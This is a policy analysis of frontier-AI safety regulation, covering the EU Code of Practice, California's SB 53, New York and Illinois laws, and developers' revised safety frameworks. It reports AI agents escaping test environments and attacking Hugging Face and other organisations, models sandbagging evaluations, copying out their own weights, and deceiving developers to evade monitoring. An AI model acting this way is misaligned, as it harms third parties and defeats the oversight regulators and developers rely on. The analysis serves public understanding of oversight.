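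The developer must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes discrimination, harm to the environment and concentration of power. It can decide whether its model poses these other risks, a choice it doesn't have with the four.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each risk, the developer tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse because it has detected a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

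The developer then compares the results with a set of risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. Otherwise a model could pass the top tier and the developer would have no rule for what to do next.

Suppose a developer defines three tiers for cyber offence. A first-tier model can find known software flaws, a second-tier model can find new flaws in small programs, and a third-tier model can break into a well-defended company network without help. The developer places a model in the third tier if it completes 10 of 20 test attacks. Its new model completes 9. But the Code requires a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and customers may later give the model better tools. If the margin is two attacks, the developer has to treat this model as third-tier and apply the safeguards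 it listed for that tier.

If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer can't proceed and must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As in Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments, the developer decides where the tiers lie and what counts as acceptable, but the Code requires it to justify those decisions to a regulator that can ask for more evidence.

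### The model report and outside evaluators

The developer makes that case in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. It also describes the limits of the safeguards and the developer's plans for the next six months.

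If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with the main justification. For its most capable models, the developer normally sends an update every six months.

Independent experts must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. The other is for a developer that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company might stretch the second exception to avoid outside scrutiny, since it judges the candidates itself, but it must justify its decision in the model report.

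After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings. In most cases, it also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### Security and incident reports

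The Code asks each developer to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insiders include AI models, because a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company. The Code does not name foreign governments as attackers, but a developer that expects them to attack must plan for it.

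Samwald and colleagues then list specific measures, such as encrypting the weights and limiting how much data can leave through an interface. A developer can substitute its own measures if they achieve the same purpose. The security commitment no longer applies once a model is less capable than one anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

When something goes wrong, the deadline depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

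| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

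### How "clear responsibilities" became a checklist

Commitment 8 is about who inside the company manages systemic risk. Its main measure tells developers to define "clear responsibilities" at all levels, as suits their structure, and almost any company could claim to have done that. The Code narrows the phrase by naming four responsibilities, and then describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

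1. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
2. The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
3. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors them.
4. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks the whole system and reports to the board.

This is close to the "three lines" model that banks use, which separates the people who take risks, the people who monitor those risks, and the auditors.

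In October 2026 the Publications Office of the EU released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this one commitment. It uses three standard methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for the measure on responsibilities.

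A developer might want a checklist because it settles questions about how the Code applies in advance, so the company doesn't have to argue about them. Suppose the executive who monitors risk also leads a team that trains models. Training models is research and development, so the company falls outside the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient. The company can keep her in both roles, but it has to show in some other way that its responsibilities are clear and suitable. If her team only builds safety tests, the Code's wording is less clear, and a reader has to rely more on the rule's purpose, which is presumably to stop her from checking her own work.

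The study does not amend the Code, and a company can still defend a different arrangement. But the AI Office can now use the published checklist to ask a company why it departed from specific items. The risk is that a company fills the four posts on paper while its research executives still make every decision.

### How the experts wrote it

The Commission appointed the Code's chairs and vice-chairs nine months before the text was finished, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the safety chapter. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation at the time of the Seoul summit, and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of the AI Act's influence outside Europe.

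About a thousand participants commented on successive drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written comments by 15 January. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described plans for a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model developers in the last round. Developers could therefore give feedback separately as well as alongside academics and campaigners.

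Several provisions became weaker during drafting. The second draft attached key performance indicators to its measures, which would have given regulators a fixed way to check whether a company had carried them out, but the final chapter has no such indicators. The second draft would also have required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved this to a list of additional risks, and in the final text it is only an example for developers to consider. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against employees who report risks. In the final text, not retaliating is one of several possible signs of a "healthy risk culture".

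The number of safety commitments fell from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final Code, mostly because the drafters merged them. For instance, the substance of the outside evaluation requirement remains, but it is no longer a separate commitment.

All these changes suited developers, but that doesn't prove developers caused them. Indicators would have become outdated quickly in a field that changes every few months, and EU law already protects whistleblowers. Still, none of the cuts changed the core procedure of tiers, tests and safeguards that the leading companies already had.

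### How much the companies were already doing

In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents for the safety measures in the Code's third draft. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages relevant to each measure. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

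That is good evidence that the drafters were not inventing a new way to manage risk, but weaker evidence that the Code asks for nothing new. A company's passage can be relevant to a measure without being as strict, and the company may follow its written practice badly or not at all. With only five companies out of more than a dozen, most also had no precedent. The search covered a draft, so it can't show how well the final wording matches.

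METR's comparison of twelve companies in December 2025 gives a rough idea of where precedent was common and where it was missing.

| Subject | Companies that covered it, out of 12 | What the EU Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | Yearly review, including any breaches |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Measurable tiers for all four risks, with at least one not yet reached |
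| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No further development unless the risks are acceptable |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | Assessment by every signatory |

METR did this count five months after the Code came out, so a few of the policies may already have reflected it. That makes the low figure for manipulation more striking.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies and joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks the overlap exists because it is much easier for regulation to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does yet. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether developers can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry down. In early 2026 he wrote that requiring developers to have a scaling policy had become a large part of the most promising legislation, but that no law had come close to requiring specific,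 ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

The Code mostly fits Karnofsky's account. Its stopping rule requires a pause under certain conditions, but the developer defines those conditions, so the rule is as demanding as each company makes it. The section on manipulation fits less well, because the drafters kept it even though hardly any company had a precedent for it. Karnofsky is describing what is easy in the present political climate, and he expects this could change.

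The EU Code's standards depend only partly on what companies already accept. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so best practice would fall if they all came to accept less. But the Code often asks for the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice and which includes research that no company has adopted. An academic who invents a better test for sandbagging could therefore raise the standard without any developer's agreement.

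The practices the companies had adopted also came partly from others. METR proposed the scaling policy, and governments negotiated the Seoul commitments. The division of responsibilities in the Code's Commitment 8 looks more like banking practice than anything from an AI company.

The Code is best described as a procedure taken from the most careful developers, made general, with added ways for outsiders to check it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already familiar with tiers and safeguards, but the incident deadlines, random samples and unredacted reports to a regulator were a larger change. A developer that had never published a framework would find almost all of it new. The Code does not set a common limit on risk, so two signatories can follow it faithfully and accept quite different levels of danger. CSET calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice, which is accurate for the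 procedure but not for the safety of the resulting model.

### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that may never build a model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter would not apply to them. IBM and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments but were not on METR's list of companies with published policies. If either has a model with systemic risk, signing the Code commits it to writing a framework. No large Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the Commission's list.

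Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is hard to accept in full for the safety chapter, given precedents that include Meta's own published framework with risk thresholds. It is stronger for details such as free access for outside evaluators, which the Act does not mention. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk and justify its own methods to the AI Office.

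xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an over-reach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. A company known for its hostility to regulation was thus willing to accept the chapter about catastrophic risk, perhaps because that chapter was closest to what it already said it was doing.

### The first months of enforcement

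The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026 and go beyond fines. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so for now the risk is to newer models.

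The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, also asked about copyright. The Commission can fine a company just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

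The Commission said more than thirty companies had received requests across the two subjects (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)), though Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. The Commission named none of the companies at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)), so Chinese developers that never signed the Code also have to answer.

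In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen later described testing of very capable models by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and test them against attacks, but does not require outsiders to do it. The Act's preamble mentions outside testing only as one option. The firm expectation comes from the Code. If the AI Office applies that expectation to all developers, Meta could have to meet this part of the Code, or something very like it, without having signed.

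The requests followed several incidents during safety testing. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for the Code's reporting system, because the five-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident and so does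 not cover incidents the developer has missed.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these cases. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

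The Code is broader than the Act on this point. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. But the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act. If a court decided that the Act does not cover models in testing, the Commission might be unable to penalise a signatory for breaking that part of the Code.

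By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, recall or formal proceedings against a model developer under these rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To win on that basis, the Commission would first have to show that the Act applied, and then that the companies' tests and safeguards were inadequate.

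## How do American state laws make a company's own promises enforceable?

The EU Code describes in detail how a developer should test its models and decide whether a risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 leaves those decisions to the developer, but makes it illegal for a large developer to break the rules it has written for itself.

### What a company has to write

A large developer must publish a framework on its website that describes its approach to ten topics. In the copy of the statute held by AGORA, they are:

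1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those tests
4. reviewing the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
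9. making sure the company carries out these procedures
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight

SB 53 sets none of the thresholds or safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore probably meet the fifth requirement by writing that it uses no outside assessors. It is also unclear how vague a framework can be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

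Under the first topic, developers bring private standards into their own documents. If a developer writes that it will stay certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and then lets the certificate lapse, California could treat this as a breach of the framework, although no legislature has made the standard compulsory. If the developer promises to follow the current edition, its legal duties may change whenever ISO revises the standard. A developer that writes only that it "considers relevant standards" makes almost no promise that a court could enforce.

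The company must review its framework every year and publish a justification for any material change. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years.

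### Broken promises and false statements

A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a false or misleading statement. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the committee's analysis.

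The rule on statements covers a large developer's claims about following its framework. A separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers developers with less revenue, but the penalties section mentions only large developers.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. Suppose a company tells the public that a safeguard is running because a faulty dashboard shows that it is. The statement is lawful if the company had good reason to trust the dashboard. The honest mistake might also reduce the fine for releasing the model without the promised safeguard, but the company has still failed to follow its framework.

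The Attorney General may struggle to spot a broken promise from public documents, since the company writes them. Employees who manage serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. Contractors lost this protection while the bill was going through the legislature. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

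### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if a model beats a panel of virologists on a laboratory test, it will release the model only with a filter that blocks questions about making viruses more dangerous. Its new model beats the panel, but a competitor is about to launch, so the company releases the model at once and adds the filter six weeks later.

In 2024, a company that broke its own safety promises would have faced some criticism and perhaps lost some staff and customers. A state could have tried to use its general consumer protection laws, but it would have had to show that the company had misled people or acted unfairly.

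Under SB 53, the Attorney General needs to show only that the company promised the filter and released the model without it, not that anyone was harmed. The company could pay up to $1 million, and up to another $1 million if it claimed in its transparency report that the filter was in place.

A $2 million penalty is small for a large developer. It is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, while the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million. But SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If a court counted each day without the filter as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for six weeks would be $42 million.

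Now suppose the company rewrites the promise the day before the release, so that it commits only to "safeguards we consider appropriate". The model is just as dangerous, but the company has probably not broken its framework. It has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification must not be misleading, but SB 53 does not require it to be good. "Our competitors release similar models without a filter" might be enough. The company would then probably face only embarrassment and the reactions of the public and its own staff.

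Because SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a change, the company could also change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. During those weeks, the framework on its website would still include the promise to use the filter. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer must follow the published version or the one it has just adopted. A cautious company would publish the change before the release. A company that rewrote the promise only after the release would still be liable for the earlier breach.

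### The disputes so far

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, which could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek the penalties.

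The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a gap in California's incident-reporting rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

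Legislators narrowed some of the categories in the bill's earlier versions to incidents that cause actual harm. Under the EU Code, by comparison, a serious cybersecurity breach can require a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch behaviour that could breach another organisation's security.

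California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, but did not seek SB 53's penalties. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a considerable number of people.

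The allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are still close to the subject of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

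The older law gives California some advantages. SB 53 provides only for fines, while in this case the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines it seeks are smaller, at $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach the $1 million that a single violation of SB 53 can cost. California could also argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

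OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. If California wins, it will show that false safety promises were riskier before SB 53 than most companies assumed.

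Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. This claim is much broader than one about a broken promise, and SB 53 would do little to support it, because a company can follow its framework and still build a dangerous model.

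### New York removed its minimum standard

New York's legislature originally tried to deal with that problem. As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act required developers to have reasonable protections and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it offered recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. In the virus filter example, rewriting the framework would not have been a complete defence, because the state could still have argued that releasing the model was unreasonable.

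New York then dropped the restriction on releasing dangerous models. According to CSIS, it also dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, and added loss of control to the risks developers must address. As in California, a developer now mainly has to publish a framework and follow it.

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California settled on a version the industry could accept, New York's law and a bill in Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. This is plausible, since the same companies lobbied in each state. One state's compromise can therefore limit what other states require.

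### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must write a report and identify any failures to comply.

Audits make violations harder to hide, but they don't make a weak framework stricter. In the virus example, an auditor who compared the model's release date with the date of the filter would find the broken promise, even if no employee had reported it. But the auditor would find no breach if the company had rewritten the promise before the release.

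Illinois also places legal duties on auditors, who may face penalties if they do not meet them. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers, many of whom work in small organisations, from offering audits. Developers would then have fewer auditors to choose from, and those left would probably be less independent.

California had planned to require audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53 before the bill passed. The state may be returning to the idea. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article, reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that created a state framework for independent AI auditing.

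### How the laws compare with the EU Code and Seoul

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine share four measures, and nearly all also require developers to secure their models. They differ more on outside checks and on what counts as a reportable incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
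|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Yearly audit from 2028 | Required, with two exceptions |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Listed as an example of good practice; a separate EU law applies |
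| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Fines come from the AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The European rules also apply to more models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more above the European threshold of 10^25. Developers often keep operation counts secret, so the real number of models above each threshold is probably higher.

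The Seoul signatories voluntarily promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Neither California's nor New York's law requires this. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in April 2026, but no authority could have forced the company to hold it back. However, if a developer copies the Seoul promise into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for breaking that promise.

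CSIS doubts that the state laws resemble the EU's rules because of a Brussels Effect, in which other governments copy the EU. It points out that the American threshold comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its rules for these models. Many of the same people then worked on both the American and the European rules. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before he helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53. The companies that commented on the drafts were also largely the same. Because of this overlap, a shared clause is weak evidence that one government influenced another.

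### Could Congress replace the state laws?

Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

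In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace existing and future state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, but would also impose federal duties that CSIS considers similar to those in the state laws. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but their standards would not become purely voluntary again.

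SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's rules on incident reports if it is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must tell the Office, and any later failure to meet it violates SB 53. California could therefore fine a company for failing to follow federal guidance that is not binding anywhere else.

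This option covers only incident reporting. If Congress required safety frameworks without pre-empting the states, a developer would still have to follow California's rules on them. It might publish a single document for both, as long as it covered all ten of California's topics.

By early December 2026 Congress had not replaced the state laws. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, but any bill would normally need Trump's signature. A bill that only cancels state laws will probably struggle in the new Congress. One that also sets national duties, like the June draft, has a better chance, particularly since OpenAI now says that state laws could become the basis for a national standard.

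According to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, senators were also drafting a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. A developer could not avoid these duties by rewriting its own framework. If Congress instead cancelled the state laws without replacing them, California might still be able to sue over misleading safety claims under its general consumer law, but the specific fines for breaking a framework would disappear.

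## What have AI developers changed in their safety frameworks?

SB 53 and the EU Code let developers decide how to organise their safety documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their voluntary framework and wrote a second document for the law. Google rewrote its only framework, and xAI retitled its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. The law's influence is easiest to see in definitions, lists of risks and review procedures, and much harder to find in the thresholds at which a company has to act.

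*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of AI developers' safety frameworks up to September 2026. Twelve developers had published a framework, and seven of them had revised it at least once. The table shows the latest texts from seven large developers.

| Developer | Main framework, latest version | Separate compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework 2, July 2026 |
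| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | None found |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | None found |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | None found |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | None found |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None found |

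Microsoft's document is the framework it has had since February 2025, although OpenAI later chose the same title for its compliance text.

### Anthropic and OpenAI write a second document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains the company's voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now promises "separate documents" wherever legal requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers.

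Anthropic moved some material from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. The February rewrite of the policy removed plans for security audits, including independent checks of the company's risk assessments and tests by well-known experts. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can fine Anthropic for breaking that promise, but the promise is vaguer than the old plans and so harder to break. Anthropic did not mention the move in its published explanation of the rewrite.

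Anthropic has changed its thresholds first in its voluntary policy and then in its compliance framework, the legal document. It revised the voluntary threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and made a matching change to the compliance framework 13 days later. In July it changed the threshold for automated AI research in the same order, 16 days apart. In the compliance framework's changelog, Anthropic says it made the changes to align the framework with the voluntary policy. Outsiders cannot check the changelog against the framework's three earlier versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them from the site that hosted them.

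OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. It serves as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller document that the EU Code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and the new document as applying parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

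OpenAI also divides responsibility by region. Its American operating company is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

### OpenAI's definitions beside the two laws

California's law concerns catastrophic risk and the AI Act concerns systemic risk. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both and takes most of its definitions from the legal texts.

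| Subject | OpenAI's wording | Closest legal wording | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" | SB 53: death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Leaves out serious injuries |
| Crimes by an AI acting alone | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" | SB 53: the same four crimes in the same order | Puts them under loss of control, which SB 53 lists separately |
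| Loss of control | Inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | EU Code: the same phrase | Names fewer causes, leaving out self-replication and power-seeking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials" | EU Code: the same phrase | Almost nothing |
| Cyber offence | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | EU Code: the same phrase | Almost nothing |
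| Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behavior" | EU Code: strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs | Leaves out beliefs and personalised targeting |

Safety researchers writing their own definition of loss of control would be unlikely to include extortion, let alone list the same four crimes in the same order. The figure of 50 deaths also does not come from OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

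OpenAI's omission of serious injuries could matter. An AI-assisted attack on hospital computers that killed ten people and seriously injured 200, while causing less than $1 billion of damage, would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI can still treat such an attack as severe because it introduces its figure with the word "including", and California would apply the statute's definition to the company's legal duties in any case.

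OpenAI also borrowed from the EU Code in its section on security. The section's headings are the protection of unreleased model weights, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", insider threats and security assurance. An appendix to the Code covers the same four subjects in the same order, with nearly the same titles.

OpenAI uses one document for both laws, so the text that California enforces includes commitments OpenAI made because of the EU. One of these concerns manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. California might still be able to fine OpenAI for breaking that commitment. OpenAI could respond that SB 53 covers only the parts of the document about catastrophic risk, and no court has decided the question.

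### The thresholds come from the older policy

AI developers have changed the headings in their safety frameworks more than the rules under them. OpenAI, for example, sorts models into three risk tiers for chemical and biological threats. A second-tier model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A third-tier model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help. These descriptions are almost word for word the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, which METR reproduces in its comparison of the voluntary policies.

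OpenAI's new heading also covers radiological and nuclear threats, as the EU Code requires, but neither of these tiers describes a model that could help someone create such a threat. OpenAI says this is because much of the relevant information is secret and nuclear material is hard to obtain, and that it will keep studying the subject. EU law has therefore added to the list of risks but has not yet led to a new threshold.

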